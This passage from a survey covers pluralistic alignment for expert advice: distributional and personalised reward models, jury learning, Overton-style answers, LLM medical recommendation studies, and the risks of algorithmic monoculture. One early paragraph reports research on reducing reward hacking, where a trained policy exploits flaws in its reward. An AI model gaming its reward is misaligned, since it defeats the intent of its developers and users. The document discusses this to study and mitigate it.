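A second version learns from comparisons, using invented ratings that place the preferred answer a fixed distance above the rejected one. If the data contained every vote, surgery would be preferred six times and rejected four times. The model could then predict two peaks in the ratings for surgery even if all ten specialists were indifferent and had tossed coins.

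### What a wide spread can mean

A reward model could predict a wide spread for surgery because experts are split, because raters are inconsistent, or because it has seen too few similar cases. Distributional preference learning is meant to leave out the uncertainty that comes from having too few cases, and its spread for surgery would remain wide even with unlimited data. But with limited data the predicted spread can be wrong, and the output doesn't show when it is.

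Training several models on the same data is one way to measure uncertainty due to limited data, since their predictions tend to differ most on unfamiliar cases. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) separates this uncertainty from the variance between annotators and reduces the reward when either is high. In small grid worlds and simulated robot tasks, this led to up to 93.6% fewer cases of the policy exploiting flaws in the reward. The annotators were simulated, so the tests provide little evidence about experts.

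None of these reward models distinguishes experts who disagree from raters who are noisy. Doing so still requires repeat judgments from the same people. The eye, X-ray and skin studies used doctors' labels, but none of the reward-model experiments used labels from professionals who disagreed about their own field.

### What the policy does with the spread

A developer can set an answer's reward to the mean of its predicted distribution minus a multiple of the standard deviation, or to a low quantile of that distribution. Wang and colleagues used the first rule, with a multiple of 0.4, to choose the best of several answers. This raised accuracy by less than 0.4 percentage points in every setting. Fang and colleagues also got better answers by selecting on lower quantiles, but they measured quality with another reward model that outputs a single score, so an answer could not score higher for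 preserving a minority view.

Siththaranjan and colleagues have stronger evidence from prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer to a safe one for 25% of these prompts. Scoring answers by the 1% quantile of the categorical model cut this to 13% and lowered accuracy on helpfulness only from 68% to 66%. A low quantile works well here because it lets the raters who objected to harm overrule those who found the answer helpful.

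The same veto applies when the objection is a legitimate difference of opinion. The table uses the means and standard deviations from the ten-specialist case.

| Treatment | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean − 0.4 standard deviations | 1% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 3 | 10 | −1.0 | −20.3 |
| Drugs | 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Waiting | 0 | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.5 |

Surgery drops from first place to last under either rule. It ends up behind waiting, which no specialist ranked first and six ranked last.

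Penalizing the spread of ratings benefits bland answers most. Suppose six specialists rate a recommendation of surgery 10 and four rate it 2, while all ten give 5.5 to a reply that advises the patient to discuss the options with a doctor. Surgery has the higher average, 6.8, but a penalty of 0.4 standard deviations lowers its score to 5.2, below the bland reply's 5.5. If the policy starts out equally likely to give either reply and β is 0.1, training makes it give the bland one about 94% of the time. Most replies then omit both the recommendation of surgery and the objections to it, even though the reward model has recorded the disagreement.

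If the four have noticed a danger that the six missed, the penalty is an advantage. The spread alone doesn't show whether they have.

A system can instead abstain when a comparison is too close. Wang and colleagues take the share *p* of samples in which one answer beats the other and calculate the uncertainty as $1 - |2p - 1|$. A 60/40 split between surgery and drugs gives 0.8, while drugs against waiting gives 0 because the samples all agree. Leaving out the 30% of cases with the highest uncertainty raised accuracy by 4.6 to 7.3 points on RMB, a test of helpfulness and harmlessness. An ordinary reward model can also abstain when two scores are close, so the method should be compared with that simpler rule. Abstaining during training also has a drawback, because dropping the uncertain pairs removes the contested cases from what the policy learns.

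Raghu and colleagues intended their predictions to identify patients who need a second opinion. For our patient, a second opinion would keep the choice open, and the system wouldn't have to know why the specialists differ. If the first doctor is one of the six who favour surgery, a colleague chosen at random from the rest of the panel has a four in nine chance of recommending drugs.

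## Separate models for individual experts and schools of thought

A wide predicted spread shows that specialists disagree about surgery, but not which ones object or what they would recommend instead. A developer who has stored an identifier with each vote can train a model to predict what a particular specialist, or a group of like-minded ones, would prefer. For our patient, that would keep both complete rankings, one held by six specialists and the other by four.

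### Telling the model who is judging

*Who Said What* (Guan, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) describes an early system that modelled doctors individually, using eye photographs that 31 doctors had graded for diabetic disease. The system had one shared image network and a separate output layer to predict each doctor's grades. Only a few doctors had graded each photograph, so training on it adjusted only those doctors' output layers. For a new photograph, the system predicted all 31 doctors' grades and took a weighted average, which was more accurate than the prediction of a network trained on the doctors' average opinion.

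As in quality control, a doctor from a minority school could lose influence, because a layer gained weight by helping to predict other doctors' grades. Guan and colleagues point out an opposing effect, that a layer can also improve the average when its errors differ from those of the other layers.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, compared several designs for language models:

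- a separate reward model for each person, trained only on that person's labels
- one reward model that reads the person's identifier before the prompt
- one reward model with a learned vector for each person
- an encoder that turns a person's past labels into a code, which the reward model then uses
- a language model that reads the person's three most relevant past judgments.

The learned vector did best. Its training minimises

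$$-\alpha \log P(a \succ b \mid u) - (1-\alpha) \log P(a \succ b \mid u_0),$$

where *u* stands for the person who preferred answer *a*, and $u_0$ for a generic user. The second term lets the model learn what people have in common. This design was up to 6% more accurate than separate reward models, which came second. The plain identifier failed on the dataset with the most disagreement, and the model that read past judgments did little better than guessing.

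Most of the gains came from two datasets with simulated people. In the third dataset, five human annotators compared summaries of Reddit posts, and all the designs except the last performed about equally well. These annotators disagreed less, so there was less to personalise.

Sharing one model can also hurt dissenters. One simulated user agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. A reward model trained on everyone's pooled labels failed to capture this user's preferences, the learned vector captured them in part, and a separate model preserved them. But fine-tuning on one simulated user's preferences lowered scores on tests of safety and reasoning by up to 20%, though fine-tuning on the Reddit data caused hardly any loss.

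Separate reward models take more training and storage, but Shirali and colleagues give a theoretical reason to use them. They studied when methods without a reward model, such as DPO, find the policy with the highest average reward across different types of people. Even if every type labels every pair, a loss that reliably finds this policy can use only the pairs on which all types agree. With the ten specialists, such a loss would use the comparison of drugs against waiting and discard both comparisons that involve surgery.

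### Groups inferred from the votes

NUTMEG needs to know in advance which school each specialist belongs to, but other methods infer the groups from the votes. *MiCRo* (2025) assumes that each vote comes from one of *K* hidden groups, each with its own Bradley–Terry scores:

$$P(a \succ b) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k(x)\, \sigma(r_{k,a} - r_{k,b}).$$

The weight $w_k(x)$ is the share of group *k*, which can vary with the prompt *x*.

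Suppose two groups have weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and each gives 10 points to its first choice, 5 to its second and 0 to its third. The model then predicts that 60% prefer surgery to drugs, 60% prefer surgery to waiting and 99% prefer drugs to waiting. These predictions almost exactly match the ten specialists' votes, which a single set of scores couldn't reproduce.

If the developer knows which votes came from the same person, an algorithm can sort people into groups. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) describes one that starts with *K* sets of scores, assigns each person to the set that best explains their votes, refits each set to its members' votes, and repeats until the groups stop changing. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) instead gives each person individual weights on a few shared reward functions, so a specialist could be mostly in one school but lean towards the other on some questions.

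### Choosing a jury

Jury learning lets the user decide whose predicted votes count. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, used 107,620 social-media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people. To predict how a particular rater would score a comment, their model combines a representation of the comment with learned vectors for the rater and the rater's demographic groups. The user fills a jury's 12 seats with individuals or with members of chosen groups. The system then draws 100 juries that match these choices, averages the predicted ratings within each, and reports the median of those averages.

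The model's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier and 0.81 for a version given only the raters' groups. So a model of a typical member of each group would have missed much of what set the raters apart. Some of the improvement probably comes from modeling level noise, because Gordon and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding a fixed offset for each rater made predictions far more accurate.

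The researchers also asked online moderators to design juries. On average, the 16 juries they could analyse changed 13.6% of the standard classifier's verdicts. The original raters had disagreed more about the comments whose verdicts changed than about the others.

Suppose a hospital applies this to our patient, with a jury of five that decides by majority. If three seats go to specialists who favour surgery and two to those who favour drugs, the verdict is surgery, and reassigning one of the three seats to a specialist who favours drugs reverses it. Gordon and colleagues' system can search for the smallest change to the jury that would flip a verdict. A careful user could use this search to see how much the verdict depends on the jury's composition, but an insurer could also use it to find which seat to reassign to get the verdict it prefers.

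### Judges trained to imitate business experts

Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, tested personalised judges on professionals with at least five years' experience: 12 in natural language processing, 11 in computer science and four in materials chemistry. The experts used six dimensions to score 307 product ideas that AI systems had generated from patents.

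The judges were language models with up to nine scored examples in the prompt. A personalised judge's prompt contained examples scored by the expert it had to predict, an aggregate judge's prompt contained examples scored by other experts, and a third kind of judge had only the rubric. The table gives the experts' agreement with each other (Krippendorff's alpha) in two of the fields, then the overlap between each judge's choice of better ideas and the expert's. The overlap is the number of ideas that both the judge and the expert placed above their own median, divided by the number that at least one of them did.

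| Dimension | Alpha, language processing | Alpha, materials chemistry | Overlap, aggregate judge | Overlap, personalised judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Technical validity | −0.03 | −0.28 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Innovativeness | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Competitive advantage | −0.08 | −0.02 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Need validity | −0.23 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Market size | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

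Experts often agreed no more than chance would predict, but agreement varied by field. On market size, alpha was 0.48 in language processing and 0.08 in materials chemistry. There were only four chemistry experts, so one unusual person could account for much of the difference.

Hirota and colleagues also found that experts agreed more about which ideas were better than about exact scores, and they take this as evidence that the differences are structured rather than noise. But the two measures differ in how much agreement they show by chance. Two experts who each picked half the ideas at random would have an alpha near 0 but an overlap of about a third.

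Personalised judges matched their expert's scores more closely than aggregate judges did for most dimensions and model sizes. The overlap figures suggest that they learned more than how strict the expert was. Those figures measure each expert and judge against their own median, which removes differences in strictness, and the personalised judge was still closer to the expert on five of the six dimensions.

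The predictions were still poor. With GPT-5 mini as the judge, personalising raised alpha from 0.19 to 0.40 for need validity and from 0.05 to 0.26 for market size, but lowered it from −0.03 to −0.12 for competitive advantage. All six values are well below the conventional minimum of 0.67.

One expert gave an idea for customising medical-records software 2 out of 5 for innovativeness because similar uses were already known. The personalised judge also gave it a 2, but the aggregate judge gave it a 4. This case shows how pooled examples can shift a standard, but across all the ideas, innovativeness was the dimension where the aggregate judge had the better overlap.

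### Experts who change their scores

A personalised judge needs an expert whose scoring is fairly stable. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) studied nine experts who had scored the same kind of ideas, and had experts rescore some of those ideas about three months later. The scores stayed the same in 37.5% of cases, rose by one point in 37.5% and fell by one point in 25%. These percentages are all multiples of one eighth, so the sample may have been very small.

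If the figures are typical, they limit how often any model can match an individual expert's scores. Suppose an expert gives each score *k* with a fixed probability $p_k$. The chance that she gives the same score twice is the sum of the $p_k^2$, which is at least the square of the largest probability. If that chance is 37.5%, even a perfect model of her could match at most √0.375, or about 61%, of her scores.

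The doctors who graded eye photographs were more consistent. Guan and colleagues report that a doctor gave a photograph the same grade on a second look 70.7% of the time, while two doctors agreed 55.4% of the time. If the two figures are comparable, the 15-point gap reflects stable differences between doctors and makes up about a third of their total disagreement. The rest is individual doctors' inconsistency, which a model of one doctor shouldn't reproduce.

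Lin and colleagues also tested what helps a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, match an expert's scores exactly. Without any information about the expert, it matched between 2% and 34% of scores, depending on the expert. They compared fine-tuning with model editing, which makes targeted changes to a model's weights. Editing with only the expert's professional background did better for five of the nine experts, but by at most 5 percentage points. When fine-tuning did better, the margin was up to 26 points.

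Adding the expert's stated criteria to the editing material lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts, in one case by 13 points. When the reasoning behind sample scores was added as well, accuracy for seven was still lower than with background alone. The experts may not be able to put their standards into words, or they may have described standards they adopted later, since they filled in the questionnaire after scoring. Scored examples were more useful. The first raised average accuracy from 16.1% to 21.7%, and six raised it to 25.4%. With more than six, accuracy fluctuated. The gain from a single example ranged from 2.5 to 8 points, depending on which example was used.

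The researchers conclude that judgments of value or the wider market are harder to match than judgments based on a proposal's text. Average accuracy under editing was 36% for technical validity and 4% for innovativeness. Random guessing on a five-point scale would be right 20% of the time, so the model must have favoured innovativeness scores that the experts rarely gave. A larger or better-calibrated model might score innovativeness much more accurately.

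### How little two labels per case reveal

Suppose ten specialists label 1,000 cases, with two specialists per case. Each labels 200 cases, but any two specialists have only about 22 in common. If the profession agrees on half of all cases, only about 11 of those 22 help show whether the two belong to the same school. With 100 specialists, each labels 20 cases, and most pairs have no cases in common.

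A model can make up for some of this by comparing similar cases. Most of Gordon and colleagues' raters had labelled only about 20 comments each, and individual vectors still improved the predictions. Dong and colleagues found that a method designed to learn from few examples needed only 30 to 300 comparisons from a new user to come close to a reward model trained on that user's full data. Assigning the new user to the most similar existing user worked barely better than ignoring identity. These users were simulated and perfectly consistent, so real specialists would probably need to provide more comparisons.

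Grouping specialists puts more data behind each prediction, but the algorithm returns *K* groups even if no real groups exist. Imagine 100 identical specialists who each toss a coin to decide whether to recommend surgery in ten disputed cases. If the algorithm splits them in half by how often they chose surgery, one group will have chosen it about 62% of the time and the other about 38%. The groups look like two schools, but on ten new cases both would choose surgery about half the time. A developer should therefore test the groups on votes that were not used to form them.

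Even groups that predict new votes may not correspond to professional theories. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) points out that preference labels contain no explicit signal about what each component of such a model should mean. One group could be specialists who like long answers. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) considers it impossible to recover the true groups from the data, so it looks for any set of reward functions that reproduces the vote shares. That may be enough to predict a 60/40 split, but a patient who wants to know why specialists differ needs groups that correspond to real positions.

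Saravanan and colleagues propose a rule for deciding when to personalise. For each comparison, the developer asks for more information if many evaluators would abstain, personalises if the persistent disagreement is large, and otherwise treats the split as noise. Their guarantee that the rule decides one comparison correctly with 95% certainty requires about 3,800 people to vote twice, and it applies when the true values are at least 0.2 away from the rule's cut-offs. In simulations, 64 repeat votes were enough when combined with 512 ordinary votes and 64 that allowed abstention. No hospital will collect that many votes for one patient, so evidence for separate schools has to come from following the same specialists over many cases.

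### Copied errors, convenient juries and consent

When the data are good enough, separate models have two advantages over an average. A model of one school can preserve a whole treatment plan, including what to do about the blood thinner, and a hospital that selects a jury has to decide openly whose judgment to use.

A model of an individual expert can copy the errors she makes consistently, but her random slips are less of a concern because they largely cancel out over many examples. Guan and colleagues trained a small network to read handwritten digits after replacing half of the training labels with wrong ones, and it misread only 2.3% of new digits, compared with 1.0% when all the labels were correct. But a specialist who relies on an outdated death rate makes the same mistake every time, and a model trained only on her labels has no labels from her colleagues to correct it. Developers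 would need to check the facts behind each school's position before offering it as a choice.

Another objection is that users will pick whichever school suits them. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a user could exclude a relevant group or seat racist jurors, and that a platform could blame the jury for its own decisions. They recommend publishing the jury's composition so that others can challenge it, and hold the organisation responsible for the result. In medicine, they suggest a jury that reflects the patient's preferences about quality of life. It seems right to let a patient's fear of surgery influence the choice of treatment, but it shouldn't influence the estimated death rate. Selecting specialists to match the patient's preferences changes both, unless the developer models the specialists' treatment choices and risk estimates separately.

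Experts may also object to being modelled. Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities* reports that Grammarly withdrew a tool that simulated feedback "inspired" by named academics and writers, none of whom appear to have given permission. The journalist Julia Angwin filed a class action in March 2026. Specialists who label cases under contract at least know that a developer will use their work, but a specialist who agrees to label 200 cases has not necessarily agreed to a model that keeps voting in their place.

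Removing names gives little protection on a panel of ten, where a specialty and an age may be enough to identify someone. Modelling whole schools of thought exposes individuals less, if the schools are real and have enough members. A contract for an individual expert's model could set out who may use it and for how long, and let a specialist who changes her mind about surgery update or withdraw the model.

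## Answers that set out several defensible positions

A developer with accurate models of both schools still has to decide what our patient reads when she asks for advice. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways a language model can express disagreement.

Overton pluralism means covering all the reasonable positions in one answer. The name comes from the Overton window, political science's term for the range of policies that the public finds acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues call a position reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant share of people would agree with it. For our patient, an Overton answer would explain the case for surgery and the case for drugs. It could cover waiting in one sentence, since no specialist ranks it first, but that sentence should mention that four specialists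 prefer it to surgery.

Steerable pluralism means answering faithfully from a position that the user or developer specifies. If the patient says she would accept a shorter life to avoid the risk of dying in an operation, the model should reason as the four do and recommend drugs. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a change in the answer doesn't prove that the new answer is faithful. If the model now told her to wait, it would be responding to her fear, but all ten specialists rank waiting below drugs.

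Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a chosen population does. With the ten specialists as the population, the model would recommend surgery in 60% of conversations and drugs in 40%. This is useful for simulating a survey. But the developer has to choose the population, and the model will often express harmful opinions that are common in it.

### Different advice on different days

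A patient who asks a distributional model only once gets one recommendation and no sign that the other treatment was almost as likely to be recommended. If she asked in five separate conversations, she would have a 91% chance of seeing both treatments, but she still couldn't tell whether doctors disagree or the model is unreliable.

In *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, Landon, Savage and colleagues (2025) gave six models four hospital cases that guidelines don't settle, such as whether to restart a blood thinner after a bleeding ulcer. They gave each model each case five times, in fresh sessions. In half of the 24 combinations of model and case, the recommendation never changed. In six, it split three to two, the most even split possible with five runs and two options. The models also disagreed with one another. On the blood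 thinner, three usually advised restarting it and three usually advised holding off. Most of the models discussed risks and benefits, but none explicitly told the user that the case was uncertain.

*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) found that models answered much more consistently. The study put 50 ethical dilemmas, such as whether to keep a psychiatric patient in hospital against the patient's will, to 25 physicians once and to 12 models ten times each. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option. Yet the typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases. How much a model's advice varied was almost uncorrelated with how divided the physicians were. The models may have been more consistent here than in the hospital cases partly because these dilemmas stated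 the patient's wishes and left little room for a third option.

The written explanations were broader than the recommendations. Chandak and colleagues listed the values that favoured each option, such as patient autonomy or avoiding harm, and checked how many of them each answer mentioned. The average score was 0.86 out of 1. But an answer can mention autonomy without telling the user that half the physicians would have chosen the other option.

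Some unusual advice is simply wrong. Oseledchyk, Weber and Kasenda (2026), in *Performance of large language models in ambiguous treatment scenarios*, asked four models 81 questions on which between 61 and 69 breast-cancer specialists had voted at a conference in 2025. The models chose the panel's favourite option 54% to 64% of the time. To measure how united the panel was, the researchers took the favourite's vote share *p* among *k* options and calculated

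$$100 \times \frac{p - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}.$$

If 60% of a panel votes for surgery when there are three options, the vote scores 40. Each additional point raised the odds of a model matching the panel by about 4%, so 50 more points would multiply the odds by about seven.

Oseledchyk and colleagues conclude that models amplify the prevailing evidence and that their answers scatter when the evidence is contested. But a model that gave each answer exactly as often as experts do would show a similar pattern, because it would match the majority answer 60% of the time on a 60/40 question and 95% of the time on a 95/5 question. Their review of individual answers is more informative. On 40 questions, at most two of the four models matched the panel. One oncologist read the models' reasoning on these questions and judged that 18 showed gaps in knowledge, such as overlooking a major trial. On 14 the models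 had chosen a defensible alternative, and on eight they had made a point that the panel had underweighted. A patient who receives only the recommendation can't tell which of these three cases applies.

Models also tend to supply a rule where none exists. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) asked 28 current models five questions about vaccinations for which the Australian guideline gives no directive. The models gave one in 82% of their answers. That rate is high, although the evidence is limited to five questions on one topic, with an answer key by a single doctor.

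### What a list of diagnoses can hold

Doctors often present several possibilities as a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) tested Google's diagnostic model AMIE on 302 difficult published cases. It measured top-*n* accuracy, which counts a list as correct if the final diagnosis is among its first *n* entries. AMIE's lists of ten included the final diagnosis in 59% of cases and ranked it first in 29%, compared with 34% and 16% for unassisted clinicians. Other physicians also rated how appropriate and comprehensive the lists were, so a list could earn credit for entries besides the final diagnosis.

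Several doctors' lists can be merged into one. In the SCIN collection of skin photographs, which Dolphin and Knowles (2026), in *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, used to test models, up to three dermatologists each list up to three conditions. A first place counts 1, a second place 1/2 and a third place 1/3. The weights for each condition are added up across dermatologists and divided by the total. Here is an invented case:

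| Condition | Doctor A | Doctor B | Doctor C | Sum | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eczema | 1 | 1 | – | 2.00 | 41% |
| Ringworm | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 1.83 | 38% |
| Psoriasis | 1/2 | – | 1/2 | 1.00 | 21% |

The merged list keeps Doctor C's first choice near the top, whereas a majority label would have dropped it. But the shares aren't probabilities that any doctor stated. They don't reflect how confident each doctor was, and a doctor who lists three conditions has more total weight than one who lists a single condition.

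Doctors' lists of possible conditions overlap far more than their first choices do. Dolphin and Knowles compared each dermatologist with the other two on 78 fairly hard cases. The dermatologist's list shared at least one condition with the others' lists 74% of the time, but their first choice matched the top of the others' merged list only 29% of the time. The best of three inexpensive models scored 68% and 29% on the same two measures.

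Applying the same weights to our ten specialists' treatment rankings gives surgery 40%, drugs 38% and waiting 22%. These percentages mean something different from the ones for the skin condition. The patient with the rash has one condition or another, and a skin sample may show which. No test will show which treatment was "right", so the 22% isn't the chance that waiting is. The percentages also don't show that all ten specialists prefer drugs to waiting.

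When a fact is uncertain, an answer should name the missing evidence. In *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) give the example of a patient with chest pain and breathlessness who has not had conclusive imaging of the heart's arteries. The cause could be a heart attack or Takotsubo cardiomyopathy, a different heart condition with similar symptoms. The researchers fine-tuned models to check patients' notes against diagnostic criteria and explain which ones the notes did not meet. Accuracy at recognising uncertain cases rose from at most 6% to between 59% and 66%. An answer about our patient's treatment can use this approach for her scan, but not for how much risk she should accept.

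### Rewarding coverage

Ordinary training may already push models towards Overton answers. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* argues that much of the apparent loss of variety during training comes from removing poor content and combining the points of several short answers into one longer answer.

Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, train for coverage directly. Their method, OP-GRPO, has four steps:

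1. They start from a collection of everyday situations, each with several perspectives that a language model wrote and people reviewed. They remove near-duplicates and use a language model to bring each situation up to at least five distinct perspectives.
2. They train a small model to judge whether two sentences express the same perspective.
3. They fine-tune the policy on 16,000 examples that list perspectives and then summarise them in ordinary prose.
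4. The policy writes several answers to each prompt, and GRPO favours those with the highest reward.

To calculate the reward, a program pairs the perspectives in the answer with the reference perspectives. A pair counts only if each is the other's closest match and the two are similar enough, so one vague sentence can't match several references. Leaving aside that the scores rise in steps, the reward is

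$$1.5 \times \frac{\text{matched references}}{\text{all references}} + 0.3 \times \frac{\text{distinct perspectives}}{\text{perspectives listed}},$$

plus up to 0.2 for correct formatting. If the references for our patient were the case for surgery and the case for drugs, three possible answers would score as follows before the formatting bonus:

| The answer presents | Coverage | Uniqueness | Reward |
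|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery, in two wordings | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.9 |
| Surgery and drugs | 2/2 | 2/2 | 1.8 |
| Surgery, drugs and a herbal cure | 2/2 | 3/3 | 1.8 |

The uniqueness term discourages padding. When Fu and colleagues removed it, answers kept getting longer without covering more. But the reward does not penalise the herbal cure, which is distinct from the other two. In a medical version, the developer would also have to penalise positions that match no reference.

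A second model estimated how fully each answer expressed the reference perspectives. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 47 out of 100 after OP-GRPO, up from 27 when the original model was prompted for several perspectives. GPT-5.4 scored 39 with such a prompt. Modular Pluralism, in which several models trained on different communities' texts contribute comments and another model merges them, also scored 39. On the health questions in *VITAL* (2025), prompting a single model covered more values than this modular system did. The OP-GRPO model had the advantage of training on the same kind of references. On questions from elsewhere, GPT-5.4 came first with 0.441, and the OP-GRPO model scored 0.428.

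### Asking people whether an answer represents them

Those outside questions came from *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which asked 1,208 Americans for their views on contested questions. Each person rated from 1 to 5 how well eight models' answers represented their own view. Participants also voted on one another's statements, and the researchers used the votes to group people by viewpoint. An answer covers a viewpoint if that group's average rating is at least 4, and the score is the share of viewpoints covered.

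The models scored between 0.35 and 0.41. Together, all eight models' answers would have covered only 69% of the viewpoints. A second version of the score weights each viewpoint by its number of supporters. An answer that satisfied only the six specialists would get 0.5 on the first version and 0.6 on the second, so weighting lowers the penalty for leaving out a minority.

This test can detect a caricature of a position. A program that compares sentences might accept "some doctors are nervous about operating" as the case for drugs, but the four specialists would probably rate it low. So far the raters have been members of the public. Running the test on professional questions would require recruiting specialists from each school.

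Models also cover fewer of a crowd's views once the user reveals a belief, according to *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*. If our patient says she is afraid of surgery, that is a good reason to change the recommendation, but she still needs to hear what she would give up by refusing it.

### Which positions belong in the answer

Someone has to decide which positions are defensible, and Sorensen and colleagues' two criteria, evidence and popular support, can conflict. A treatment may still have many supporters after trials have shown that it doesn't work, while a new one may have suggestive evidence and hardly any supporters. "A significant share of people" could also mean surgeons, all doctors or the public. If a position needed at least two supporters on a panel of ten, surgery and drugs would qualify, but a warning from a lone specialist who had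 spotted a real danger would not.

Published guidelines are a more open starting point, and they too sometimes conflict. *ARCagent* (2026) describes an answer in which Grok-4.20 treated graded exercise as an established therapy for chronic fatigue syndrome. The answer mentioned neither the British guideline that has ruled this out since 2021 nor any disagreement between guidelines. A system that looked up passages from four guideline sources did better on a question about diagnosis, reporting that two sets of criteria require cognitive impairment and a third does not. This approach finds only disputes that have reached the guidelines, so it misses any school of thought without a guideline of its own.

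Giving each position equal space creates false balance when support or evidence is lopsided, because readers can't tell whether specialists split six to four or 99 to one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating the support or certainty behind each position, but note that language models are bad at this. Dolphin and Knowles likewise found that their models' confidence ratings were poorly calibrated. Figures for support should therefore come from recorded votes, and the answer should include the count, as in "six of the ten specialists we asked", rather than "most specialists". It should describe the evidence separately, because the minority may be the ones who have read the latest trial.

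Length also matters. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) object that coverage scores always reward adding another perspective, even if it makes the answer harder to read or puts off people who liked the shorter version. In their study, 7,434 Americans rated answers on 20 political issues. The balanced answers had one short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence on the trade-offs. Approval from the two sides differed by less than 5% on average and was less than 10% below approval for answers that took the participant's own side. A brief account of two positions can evidently satisfy people who disagree, but the participants were judging answers about public policy and did not have to choose a treatment afterwards.

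### A recommendation and what it turns on

A patient who has to decide this week may find two balanced paragraphs fair and still not know what to do. A more useful answer would give a recommendation, the main alternative, and the fact or value that the choice between them depends on.

Suppose again that surgery adds two years of life on average but kills 3% of patients. The answer could recommend surgery if living longer matters most to the patient. It would add that four of the ten specialists would start with drugs because they give more weight to the risk of dying now. It could then include a question about how she feels about that risk. If the specialists disagreed because nobody knew whether her heart could withstand the operation, the answer should instead name the test that would show whether it could.

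Her reply would turn the Overton answer into a steerable one. There is some evidence that models respond to such information. When Chandak and colleagues reversed the value-laden details in their cases, three models changed 23% of their recommendations, compared with 3% when the researchers reran the original cases, though this difference doesn't show that the models changed the right ones.

Many patients may follow the first sentence of an answer in this format and skip the rest, so the choice of default matters. A majority vote puts surgery first, and the Borda count puts drugs first. Stating the condition ("if living longer matters most to you") makes the default easier to question. In an emergency the patient may have no time to weigh alternatives, so the recommendation has to come first and be short.

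A developer could test such answers by asking specialists from both schools whether the answers represent their views, and by asking patients afterwards what the choice depended on. A rubric could reward each of the three parts. But writing the part about what the choice depends on requires the specialists' reasons, which vote shares don't record.

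## Professional judgment when many people consult the same model

If thousands of doctors consult a model that nearly always recommends surgery, it affects many more patients than the one in our example. Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when everyone who makes a certain kind of decision relies on the same algorithm. The worry about expert advice is a chain of four claims: training narrows a model's answers, professionals adopt those answers, their judgments become more alike, and this harms the people they serve or slows the growth of knowledge. There is good evidence that post-training often narrows a single model's answers. The other three claims need separate evidence, because each could be false even if the ones before it are true.

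### Why independent errors matter

Suppose three doctors each make the right diagnosis 80% of the time and decide by majority vote. If their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896.$$

If three doctors are each right 80% of the time and always agree, their majority is also right 80% of the time, so the second and third doctors do not improve accuracy. According to *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), majority voting helps only if each judge does better than chance and the judges' errors are not highly correlated.

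A shared model can make every doctor more accurate and still make a panel less accurate. If three doctors are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 89.6% of the time. If all three follow a model that is right 85% of the time, each gains five points, which helps a patient who sees only one doctor, but their majority drops to 85%. Second opinions also become less useful, because two independent doctors are both wrong about 4% of patients, while two who follow the model are both wrong about 15%.

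*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) tested combinations of physicians and models on 2,133 written cases. The researchers pooled physicians' ranked lists of diagnoses with lists from five language models, giving more weight to higher-ranked diagnoses and more accurate sources. Mixed groups did better than groups of only physicians or only models. Each model's list omitted the correct diagnosis in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. An individual physician named the correct diagnosis in 30% to 38% of the cases a model missed. The models agreed with each other more than with physicians, especially when both answers were wrong.

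No doctor saw the models' lists, so the result supports combining separate judgments but isn't evidence for giving doctors a model's advice. The models also date from 2024 or earlier. Current ones probably miss fewer diagnoses, which leaves less for a doctor to add.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared showing people an AI's advice with having a person and an AI judge each case separately. If the two disagree, a second person breaks the tie, so the outcome is the same as a majority vote of three. Using existing data from ten tasks, including skin cancer and deepfake detection, they found that separate judgment was more accurate than AI advice in every task, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. It needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

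### Whether models make the same mistakes

Professionals could keep some independence by consulting different models, if the models make different errors. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors correlated at 0.77 on average, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research.

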